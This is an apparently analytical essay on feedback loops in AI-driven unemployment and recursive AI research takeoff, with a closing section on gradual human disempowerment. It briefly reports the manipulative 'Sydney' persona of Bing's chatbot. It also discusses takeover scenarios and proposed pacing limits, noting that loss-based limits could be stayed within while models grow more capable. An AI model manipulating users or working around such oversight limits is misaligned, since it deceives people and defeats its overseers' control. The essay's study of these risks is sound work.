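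The most original point in the reply is that computing could become too expensive. If companies automate quickly, they need more chips, data centres and electricity, and the price of computing rises. Once AI costs more than a person for some task, the company keeps the person:

- automation → (+) demand for computing → (+) price of computing → (−) automation

This is a real balancing loop, and CitriniResearch should have included it. Its strength depends on how far the price has to rise. A company will automate a task if

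p × q < w

where p is the price of a unit of computing, q is the number of units the task needs and w is the cost of a person doing it. In the scenario, an AI agent costing $200 a month does the work of a manager on $180,000 a year, so p would have to rise 75-fold to save her job. If AI costs 30% of the wage, p has to rise only 3.3-fold.

The amount of computing per task, q, also changes. If the price of computing doubles while better software halves the computing each task needs, the brake has no effect. A high price also encourages companies to build more data centres, which later lowers the price. Citadel Securities mentions $650 billion of AI investment and about 2,800 planned US data centres, which indicate both strong demand and future supply. The reply gives no data on the price of computing, so it establishes that the brake exists but not that it is strong.

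Citadel Securities also expects companies to adopt AI slowly. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, and in survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share of adults using AI every day at work had been surprisingly stable. That was useful evidence against an imminent collapse, but the survey counts users, so a person who supervises many AI agents counts only once. Slow adoption gives stabilizers more time to work, but it isn't a stabilizer itself because it doesn't get slower as layoffs rise.

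CitriniResearch left out the effect of cheaper goods. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, accepts that falling prices could soften or even prevent a crisis, but explains when they wouldn't. Companies with little competition may keep the savings. AI may do little to cut the cost of housing, health care and education, which people spend a lot on. Mortgage payments stay the same when other prices fall, so a family that has lost half its income could still lose its house.

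Citadel Securities makes a similar argument about profits, which owners can spend or invest. According to Chen, people spend about 85 cents of an extra dollar of wages and an estimated 30 to 40 cents of an extra dollar of income from capital. Moving $100 from wages to profits would therefore cut consumer spending by $45 to $55. If the $100 disappeared, as it seems to in the scenario, the cut would be $85. Spending from profits makes the loop considerably weaker, but consumption still falls unless investment or government spending makes up the difference.

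#### The accounting identity

Citadel Securities also claims that part of the story is impossible. In the national accounts, total output (Y) equals the sum of consumption (C), investment (I), government spending (G) and exports minus imports (NX):

Y = C + I + G + NX

If output rises, at least one item on the right side must rise too. A story in which productivity surges and measured output grows while total demand collapses would violate this identity.

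CitriniResearch uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the accounts but never circulates through the real economy. A fair objection is that when a company sells something AI produced, the money becomes somebody's income. Whether it then circulates depends on what that person does with it.

The identity is a weak argument against a crisis, though. Suppose output is 100, of which consumers buy 68. If consumption falls to 63 and the other components rise from 32 to 38, output has grown to 101 and the accounts balance, but shops are closing. The identity also doesn't guarantee that output will rise. Companies that expect poor sales produce less, and then output and demand fall together, as in any recession. The identity holds even when goods go unsold, because statisticians count unsold stock as investment.

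The scenario has strong growth in 2026, while AI investment is booming, and a recession with falling output by the second quarter of 2027, so it doesn't depend on the impossible combination.

#### What would all have to fail

According to Citadel Securities, a lasting collapse in demand would require all of the following:

- companies adopt AI much faster
- AI replaces nearly all human labour
- governments don't respond with spending or taxes
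- new investment absorbs almost none of the profits
- computing grows without constraint

The list is helpful because people can check each item, but every item is an extreme, and a deep recession needs much less. This makes the list a better guide to what would make a collapse permanent than to what could cause a few terrible years. Unemployment in the scenario is 10.2%, far from the end of human work. By the loop-gain rule, the gain can still be 0.8 when all the stabilizers are working, which multiplies the first shock by five. The conditions also affect one another, since faster adoption leaves governments less time to respond.

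### Why foresight may not stop companies

Managers may not hold back from layoffs even if they foresee that the layoffs will destroy their companies' own customer base. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which every company foresees this perfectly and still automates too much.

The model has N identical companies in one sector. Each replaces a share a of its jobs with AI, and each replacement saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Every replacement also reduces the sector's sales by ℓ, which is the wage times the share of it that workers spend in the sector times the share of their lost income that nothing replaces. The easiest jobs go first, so further automation gets harder, and a constant k measures how quickly. A company's change in profit per job is then

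s·a − ℓ·ā − (k/2)·a²

where ā is the average automation across all the companies. If one company automates a little more, ā rises by only 1/N as much, so the company feels only 1/N of the lost sales. It stops where the extra saving equals the extra cost:

s − ℓ/N − k·a = 0, which gives a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the companies could decide together, they would count the whole loss:

s − ℓ − k·a = 0, which gives a = (s − ℓ)/k

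The first result exceeds the second by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. This gap is zero for a monopolist, because all the lost sales are its own, and approaches ℓ/k as the number of competitors grows.

In the paper's example, AI costs 0.30 of the wage, workers spend 0.5 of their income in the sector, and they replace 0.30 of the income they lose. With the wage set at 1, the saving s is 0.70 and the lost sales ℓ are 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.35. In a sector with very many companies, each automates 0.70/k of its jobs, twice the 0.35/k that would maximize their joint profits.

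If k is 1, the results are:

| | Jobs automated | Fall in workers' income | Gain in profit per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | 70% | 49% | 0 |
| The companies decide together | 35% | about 25% | 6% of a wage |

The most striking figure is the zero gain in profit. The companies replace 70% of their staff and earn the same profit as if none of them had replaced anyone.

This supports CitriniResearch's point that foresight isn't an effective brake when companies compete, but not the claim that there is "no natural brake". Automation stops at 70% because the remaining jobs are too hard to automate at a profit, though this brake is weak and workers' losses are still enormous.

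The basic model also lacks CitriniResearch's long loop. A company's best choice depends on s, ℓ, N and k, and none of these changes when sales fall or rivals automate. Layoffs reduce demand, but weaker demand doesn't cause more layoffs, so the loop gain through demand is zero. The damage comes from all the companies making the same choice at once. In an extension where AI also raises output, companies automate partly to win a larger share of the market. Weaker demand reduces this incentive, because a share of a smaller market is worth less.

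If more expensive computing raised AI's cost from 0.30 to 0.50 of the wage, the same equations imply that companies deciding alone would automate 50% of jobs instead of 70%, and the joint optimum would fall from 35% to 15%. Higher computing costs would therefore limit automation, as Citadel Securities described, but the gap between the private choice and the joint optimum would stay at 35 percentage points.

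Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on automation fully closes the gap. In their example, the tax would be 35% of the wage for each automated job. Retraining narrows the gap by helping laid-off workers replace more of their lost income. A universal basic income doesn't change the gap, because the payment is the same however many jobs a company automates. It does raise spending in their model, so it would still stabilize demand, though not layoffs.

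They describe three of their simplifications (one sector, one period and identical companies) as conservative, meaning that the real problem is probably worse. Another simplification overstates the problem, because the basic model assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector and that whatever companies pay for AI leaves it. When an extension lets owners spend some of their profits there, the gap narrows. In this example, if every job were equally easy to automate, the sector's sales would stop falling once owners spent half their profits there.

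### When would the spiral explode?

Chen does include the loop from weak demand back to layoffs. His model follows the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers:

change in labour share = −d·f − β·π + ρ

Here d is how widely companies have adopted AI, f is how fast AI replaces labour, and π is the pressure on profits when sales are weaker than expected. The constant β sets how strongly companies respond to that pressure by automating, and ρ is the rate at which new work for people appears.

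The model has three possible outcomes. If new work appears faster than AI replaces old work, the labour share does not decline. If replacement is faster but AI improves slowly enough, the labour share declines and settles at a lower level. Above a threshold rate of improvement, the labour share falls to zero unless the government intervenes.

This distinction between a self-limiting and an explosive loop is just what the CitriniResearch scenario lacks. Unfortunately, the proof of the threshold doesn't work as printed. It concludes that a small disturbance to the labour share grows or shrinks at the rate

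λ = −[d·f′ − ρ′ + β·c]

where f′ and ρ′ measure how strongly f and ρ respond to changes in AI, and c is the share of wages that workers spend. The economy is stable if λ is negative, so a larger d·f′ makes it more stable. The text says the opposite, that stability requires d·f′ not to be too large. The sign of β looks wrong too. When wages fall, sales disappoint and companies automate more, so a larger β should make the spiral worse, but in this formula it helps. Setting λ to zero also doesn't produce the threshold that the paper states.

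The threshold also conflicts with the paper's "extreme" simulation. With the paper's own values (β = 0.30, c = 0.85 and f′ = 0.15), the formula gives a threshold of at least 0.44 a year for the AI growth rate. The simulation uses 0.40, so by the formula it should settle down, but the paper presents the result as explosive.

The labour-share equation also omits two brakes on automation. First, Chen estimates elsewhere that companies will end up automating only about half of all tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a labour share of zero. Second, π depends on sales falling short of what companies expected. Once managers expect poor sales, the shortfall disappears and the extra pressure to automate should fade, even if sales stay low.

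The simulations could still be informative, because they can follow the labour-share equation without relying on the proof. In 2,000 runs with varied assumptions, the typical result was harmless, but about 14% produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. That percentage depends on which assumptions were used and how widely they varied, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. Chen also assumes that owners spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar, well below the estimates of 30 to 40 cents, and says this makes the feedback stronger.

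His estimates of delay are useful even if his proof fails. Central banks can act within about six months, and unemployment benefits start almost at once. New spending programmes take one to three years, and large-scale retraining takes three to ten. In the scenario, less than two years pass between the share-price peak and 10.2% unemployment. Rate cuts and existing benefits would arrive in time, but a new system of payments to displaced workers might not.

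### When new jobs remove the loop

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, studied a local economy in which companies choose between keeping a full team that works with AI and using AI to replace part of it. A full team earns more from each extra customer, but the company has to pay it even when customers are scarce. The company keeps its team if

κ·M > d·W

where M is the size of the local market, κ is the extra profit a full team earns per dollar of that market, W is the full team's pay, and d is now the share of the team that AI would replace. Local workers are also local customers, so layoffs at one company shrink M for all the others:

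- companies automating → (−) local wages → (+) local sales → (−) companies automating

This is the reinforcing loop from the scenario, and it can produce two stable outcomes in the same town. If most companies keep their teams, sales are high enough to pay for them. If most have automated, no single company can afford to rebuild its team.

With the paper's central numbers, both outcomes are possible only when AI can replace between 36% and 39% of a team. Below that range every company keeps its staff, and above it every company automates, because automating is profitable even in a thriving market. With much stronger feedback, the range is 55% to 63%. These numbers are illustrative rather than estimates, but they suggest that the feedback loop determines the outcome only when automating and keeping staff are almost equally profitable.

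Falling wages narrow the range further. They reduce local spending but also make teams cheaper to keep, and in one version that saving shrinks the range to 38–39%.

New jobs can remove the loop. If displaced workers quickly replace a share χ of their lost pay in other local jobs, the difference in demand between the two outcomes shrinks to 1 − χ times its former size. When χ is 1, layoffs no longer reduce local spending, so they can't push other companies into automating, though companies may still automate to save money.

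The new jobs have to come quickly, pay about as much as the old ones and be near enough that people spend their wages in the same place. The manager who became an Uber driver earned a quarter of her old pay, so χ would be 0.25 and three quarters of the effect would remain even though she found work.

### The scenario in October 2026

CitriniResearch gave several figures for October 2026, so anyone can compare the start of the story with what happened.

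The scenario's share prices were close to the actual ones. The S&P 500 closed above 7,800 for the first time on 6 October (Randall, 2026, *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*), at 7,822.72 (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822*). The Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest non-financial companies on that exchange, was above 30,000, though the scenario doesn't specify which Nasdaq index it means.

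The job market was much stronger than in the scenario. US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October 2026, 40% above CitriniResearch's figure (ABC News, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October*, 2026). The openings rate rose from 4.5% in September (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Job openings rate little changed at 4.5 percent in September 2026*) to 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, finds that much of the increase came from office jobs that seem especially exposed to AI.

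| October 2026 | Scenario | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Close to 8,000 | 7,823 on 6 October |
| Nasdaq | Above 30,000 | Nasdaq-100 at about 31,300 on 6 October |
| Job openings | Below 5.5 million | 7.7 million |
| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | Roughly 0.9, from an unemployment rate of 4.1% |
| White-collar openings | Collapsing | Up by 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services |

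The match in share prices is weak evidence for the loop, because someone who expected AI to make everybody richer would also have predicted a boom. Job openings are a much better test because the two views imply different outcomes, and the scenario's prediction about them was wrong.

Interest rates also moved differently from the story, in which bond yields start falling in October 2026 as investors prepare for weak spending. The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) reports that traders were reducing their bets on another rate rise by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but were still watching inflation. A central bank that may need to raise rates isn't facing a collapse in demand, and it has room to cut them if demand does collapse.

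Some companies have replaced people with AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. They also cite more than 100,000 technology layoffs in 2025, over half of them attributed mainly to AI. But American employers lay off or dismiss about 1% of their workers every month, or around 1.6 million people. That rate was near its historic low in October, so AI layoffs hadn't yet visibly changed the national total.

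Some figures are less reassuring. Irwin reports that the hiring rate stayed at 3.4% despite the extra openings, and that fewer people were leaving their jobs voluntarily, which suggests they were less confident of finding another. Chen expects displacement to show up first as jobs that companies never create, which are hard to see in layoff data. In his data on 22 groups of occupations, pay grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 where exposure to AI was higher. But much of that gap already existed between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT, and the rest could be chance.

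The scenario's main events all come later, so no data from 2026 can test them. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, new claims for unemployment benefits jump to 487,000 in a week in the third quarter, and markets crash that November. The missed forecast for job openings makes this timetable less believable, but a slower version of the same loop could still begin. To detect it, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs. Cheaper production would normally raise profits, so a fall would be hard to explain unless the layoffs were reducing demand.

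## AI that speeds up AI research: what could slow the loop

Von Foerster's population curve of 1960 matched centuries of earlier data, possibly because more people once meant more ideas. Somebody improved the plough, the land then fed more people, and some of those people made further improvements:

- people → (+) ideas → (+) food and income → (+) people

The last link broke in the twentieth century, when richer parents began to have fewer children. Machines took over much of the work that extra people would have done, but a tractor can't invent a better tractor. On this reading, that is why the world economy stopped accelerating around 1960 and has grown at a fairly steady rate since. Estimates of ancient output are largely guesswork, so the history may be wrong in places. But it suggests what could happen if a company were able to spend its income on machines that invent things:

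- AI capability → (+) research done by AI → (+) AI capability

This loop drives *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. A fictional company, OpenBrain, has AI that outperforms its best programmers in March 2027 and AI that far surpasses people at every mental task by December. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the calculation behind those nine months. Its median date for superintelligence was April 2028, later than in the story, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100.

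### The threshold for acceleration

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given amount of computing power. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. A simple model is

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × R^a × A^(−b)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of software, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort, and b measures how quickly progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas.

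When AI does all the research, better software means more and better researchers. If R rises in step with A, the equation becomes

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(a−b)

Growth then speeds up only if the loop gain, a/b, exceeds 1. Software that is 1% better supplies 1% more research effort, which can support a further improvement of a/b percent before growth drops back to its old rate.

Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b). With b set at 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, the results are:

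| a | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less time | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | The same time | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 23% more time | 15 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better. At a = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, so infinitely many would fit into just under four years. As with von Foerster's infinite population, this result means that the equation omits whatever would end the growth.

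At a = 0.7, growth slows but never stops, and software still improves 1,000-fold in 15 years. A threat model that only requires AI to reach some dangerous level can therefore still hold when the ratio is below 1. The ratio mostly affects how long everyone else has to respond.

### How computing power and people can cap the loop

Research effort probably can't keep rising in step with software, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that combines research labour, L, with the computing power available for experiments, C:

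L^0.55 × C^0.45

If this is R in the equation above, and AI labour rises in step with software while the number of chips stays the same, R rises only as A^0.55. An a of 1.2, which would otherwise make the loop explosive, then has the effect of only 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66, so each doubling takes about 27% longer than the one before.

The loop regains its full strength if computing power grows as fast as labour, and part of its strength if better software lets researchers run the same experiment on fewer chips.

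Tasks that only people can do impose a harder cap. If people have to do a share h of the work at their usual speed, and AI does the rest s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a computer gains from a faster part. With h at 0.2 and s at 100, research goes 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise that above 5.

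Once R reaches such a ceiling, only the A^(−b) term still changes. With b = 1, each doubling of software then takes twice as long as the one before. But the ceiling lasts only as long as h stays constant, and AI companies are trying to reduce h.

### What the models include

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the scenario's forecasting models with a new one, the AI Futures Model. The table shows how the old and new models treat the main factors that could slow the loop.

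| Candidate | Type | *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Balancing loop | Included | Included |
| Computing power and energy | Fixed limit at first, but supply and prices respond over years | Hardware held constant | Growth in supply taken as given |
| Slow experiments | Fixed limit | Included roughly | Training time added in 2026 |
| Work that needs people | Fixed limit that recedes as AI improves | Included until AI can do all the research | Included until AI can do all the research |
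| Finance | Balancing loop with a delay | Left out | Only through the assumed supply of computing power |

Since mid-2026 these forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, so government action is deliberately left out. Anyone who uses them to predict what will actually happen has to add its effects.

### Ideas get harder to find

As software improves, the remaining improvements become harder to find, which slows further progress:

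- software level → (+) difficulty of the next improvement → (−) rate of progress → (+) software level

This is a true balancing loop. It tightens as the software gets better, and it has almost no delay.

It's wrong to say that the takeoff forecast in *AI 2027* ignores diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need for each step without AI's help, and then divide by how much AI would speed them up:

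| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5-fold, rising to 25-fold | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25-fold, rising to 250-fold | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligence at every mental task | 95 years | 250-fold, rising to 2,000-fold | 0.16 years |

(These are medians, and the four years exclude a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.)

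Without AI, each step would take people nearly five times as long as the one before. In the forecast, progress still speeds up because the help from AI grows even faster.

The formula behind the 19 years assumes that it takes 10 years of human research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best. Going from 10 years to 15 is 0.58 of a doubling in total effort. That step is expected to make research about 5 times faster, which is 2.3 doublings of speed. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives a return, r, of about 4. The next step is defined as twice as large, so it needs twice as many doublings of effort, which comes to 15 × 2^(2 × 0.58) − 15, or about 19, more years of human research.

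If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, r would be about 2.3 and the next step would take 60 years. The ratio r plays the same role as a/b, and both values are well above 1.

*AI 2027* had a separate model for when the superhuman coder would arrive, and the complaint is justified there. That model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast, as if ideas never got harder to find. The team later said they hadn't noticed this assumption. Correcting both it and their estimates of how much early AI helps delayed the coder's predicted arrival by about two years.

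The AI Futures Model is much less explosive. It is built around research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. With one author's median settings, and without gains from extra chips or better coding, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. That corresponds to an a of about 0.74 when b is 1. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. Adding the expected growth in computing power also speeds up the takeoff.

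Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more confident in the loop and conclude from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Credible estimates of the loop gain therefore fall on both sides of 1, where small errors are most likely to change the loop-gain rule's result.

The historical evidence also comes from human researchers. An AI trained on nearly everything in print might find easy improvements that people missed, in which case past returns would underestimate future ones. But thousands of copies of one AI could share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by cutting the speed-up by somewhere between 5% and 75%, a range they call a wild guess.

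### Computing power and energy

A growing workforce of AI researchers has to share a company's fixed supply of chips. The takeoff forecast holds hardware constant, so the important question is how much progress the company could still make with the chips it has.

Kokotajlo and Lifland relied partly on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the computing power. Research at leading AI companies needs more computing power than safety research does, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this figure to 40%, and used about 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. People who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own work, so they would make progress about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22 ≈ 7).

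The result depends heavily on that 40%, although a small poll is better than nothing, as the authors say. The same method gives about 14 times at 60%, and about 3 times at 20%, the bottom of the range in the poll. When the AI Futures Model included computing power for experiments, its forecast for the superhuman coder moved later by about a year.

A shortage of chips or electricity raises their price, which slows AI research as it slows automation in the labour market. Over several years, the higher price also pays for new factories and power plants, which increase supply. The AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing power as given, so it includes neither effect. It also leaves out any help from AI in designing and making chips. Its authors think this makes their slower takeoffs look too slow, and they adjust their own forecasts to compensate.

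*Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) applies system dynamics to the growth of AI and warns that this growth could end in overshoot and collapse. It lists six barriers, including shortages of electricity and training data, poor returns on investment and organised public resistance. An electricity shortage is a plausible barrier, since a data centre needs a grid connection as well as chips. But the paper's diagrams don't give loop gains, so they can't show whether a barrier would stop growth or delay it by a year.

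One of their barriers has already proved weaker than it looked. To illustrate diminishing returns, they cited an estimate that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to only 75%. By then, companies had found a substitute for simply building larger models, much as manufacturers found substitutes for copper. They had started training models to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI finds that its index of the most capable models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

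Training also takes less computing power than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which supports a central assumption of *AI 2027*, that software alone can greatly improve AI. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage could still slow the search for better algorithms.

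### Slow experiments and human work

Experiment time is another fixed limit, because some experiments take weeks however quickly the researchers think. This limit matters most in the last part of *AI 2027*, where the takeoff forecast allows 0.16 years, or about two months, for the whole final step to superintelligence. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. If the final step needs even one training run that long, the forecast is too fast.

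AI may not need a new training run for each improvement. Researchers can add many improvements to a finished model, and more efficient software shortens training runs. But until mid-2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI with new algorithms. Including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the model's developers also set a minimum length of six months for a quarter of his simulated takeoffs, in case the model was missing other steps that companies can't rush.

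Human work limits the loop less as AI improves, which is the opposite of how a stabilizer behaves. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder makes programming about 100 times faster but research only about 5 times faster, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. The formula for h and s gives that result if about a fifth of the work stays at human speed. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, by definition removes the need for people.

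A critic who thinks that human judgement will hold AI back should therefore dispute the date of that milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves see a 30% chance that closing the gap between coder and researcher is a scientific problem that would take people 2 to 15 years to solve. It's much easier to check whether code passes its tests than whether a piece of research was worth doing, so training an AI to do research well may need new methods.

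An AI company could also turn human work into a real stabilizer by requiring people to approve each major step and making the checks stricter as the models became more capable. This would slow the company down, and its competitors might not adopt similar checks.

### Finance

AI companies have to pay for their chips before they know what the resulting models will earn. If spending runs too far ahead of income, investors should eventually pull back:

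- spending on AI → (+) revenue needed to repay investors → (−) willingness to invest → (+) spending on AI

METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, said the pace of investment behind AI progress might be unsustainable even without any acceleration. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an estimate that some large technology companies needed about $600 billion in annual revenue to break even on their data centres and were about $500 billion short.

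Research is becoming expensive too. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000.

Better AI also earns more, which creates a reinforcing loop:

- AI capability → (+) revenue → (+) spending on computing power → (+) AI capability

The AI Futures Model estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, but forecasts that this growth will slow. While revenue grows that fast, investors have little reason to withdraw.

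The main weakness of the financial brake is that it acts slowly. A crash would halt new data centres, but the existing chips would still work, and a company could move them from serving customers to research. *AI 2027* goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, so investors would have to lose confidence well before the end of that period to make much difference. Finance is a more convincing brake on a takeoff that needs several more years of construction.

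### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI now writes much of the code at the leading companies, so the loop exists to some extent, but its strength is hard to measure. METR (2026) explains that most tests of AI research ability have no human results for comparison, or only results from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. The test problems are often simpler than frontier research. A company could compare its researchers with and without AI, but it is very difficult to do this reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

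#### OpenAI's agents and the overall trend

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The rise since March is evidence that the loop is getting stronger. The uneven results suggest that people are still a bottleneck, because by Amdahl's law the slowest parts of the work limit the overall speed.

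The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

On Epoch AI's index, the most capable models have improved at a steady rate since September 2024. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could already be helping a good deal, because progress would slow without it. But a loop that only offsets the growing difficulty isn't yet producing the acceleration described in *AI 2027*.

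#### Anthropic

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. An outside assessment found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on confidential material. Much of the evidence that the assessors found most informative was open to several interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

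Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. He argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would also have had good reason to give them more computing power. Once he allows for this, his estimate of AI's share falls below half.

Under the formula for labour and computing power, Anthropic would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double the pace of research on the same chips. If it also doubled its computing power, it would need only twice as much labour. On Tadepalli's account, a shortage of chips or money would therefore slow Anthropic down more than METR's figure suggests. But if Anthropic bought more chips because of AI's success, some of the effect of those chips is also part of the loop.

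The acceleration may also be a one-off. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's also roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI-driven research had added a further acceleration to the gain from reasoning, one might expect a company to show two such jumps, but each shows only one. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

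#### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

A model learns to predict text during pretraining, before it learns to reason or follow instructions. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

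gw offers a more ordinary explanation for what looks like the start of a takeoff. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model finished around March 2026 combined two years of research. Human researchers could have produced that jump by releasing their stored-up improvements at once and then using a backlog of computing power. If so, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas it should stay fast or speed up if AI is doing the work.

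General measures of capability also show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For now, the loss data are weaker evidence of a research feedback loop than the factor of seven makes them seem.

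Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve too, and it falls over time. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use loss as part of a deliberate brake, which would be a balancing loop aimed at the danger itself. Each company would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

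Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing AI, but he warns that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. The computing figures would help settle the argument between METR and Tadepalli. The clearest test would be a company whose models improved while its computing power for research stayed the same. If its progress still accelerated, chips and money would limit the loop much less than they now appear to.

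## Institutions and public resistance in scenarios of gradual loss of control

A government can raise benefits when layoffs spread and impose limits when AI research moves too fast. Both responses depend on the government still having to answer to the public. Two accounts of AI catastrophe describe how governments could stop having to do so over years or decades, without any AI system seizing power.

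### A society that stops needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and boycotting. The larger reason, in its view, is that these systems need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so both have to keep people reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

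Suppose AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles. A company that insists on human staff then loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that insists on human administrators loses ground to its rivals. Several loops could speed up the change:

- profits from AI → (+) companies' influence on policy and opinion → (−) protection of human work → (−) replacement of people → (+) profits from AI
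- expected automation → (−) investment in human skills → (−) reliance on AI → (+) expected automation
- government's reliance on AI → (−) need for citizens → (+) citizens' influence → (−) government's reliance on AI

Each loop has two minus signs, so all three are reinforcing. The second works through expectations, because few people will train for seven years to do a job that AI may take over in five.

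For the third loop, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue rather than taxes. Such a government can ignore most of its citizens as long as it pays off the army and the elite. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and it might not need to pay off an army either if AI could replace its soldiers. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which has limited even dictators.

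In culture, ideas used to need living believers, so a movement that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas without that limit. The paper gives the early and mostly harmless example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in unrelated models.

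In the scenario's milder ending, people live well but no longer decide anything important. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Either ending could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, as the economy and the state drifted away from what most people want.

### Damage that builds up

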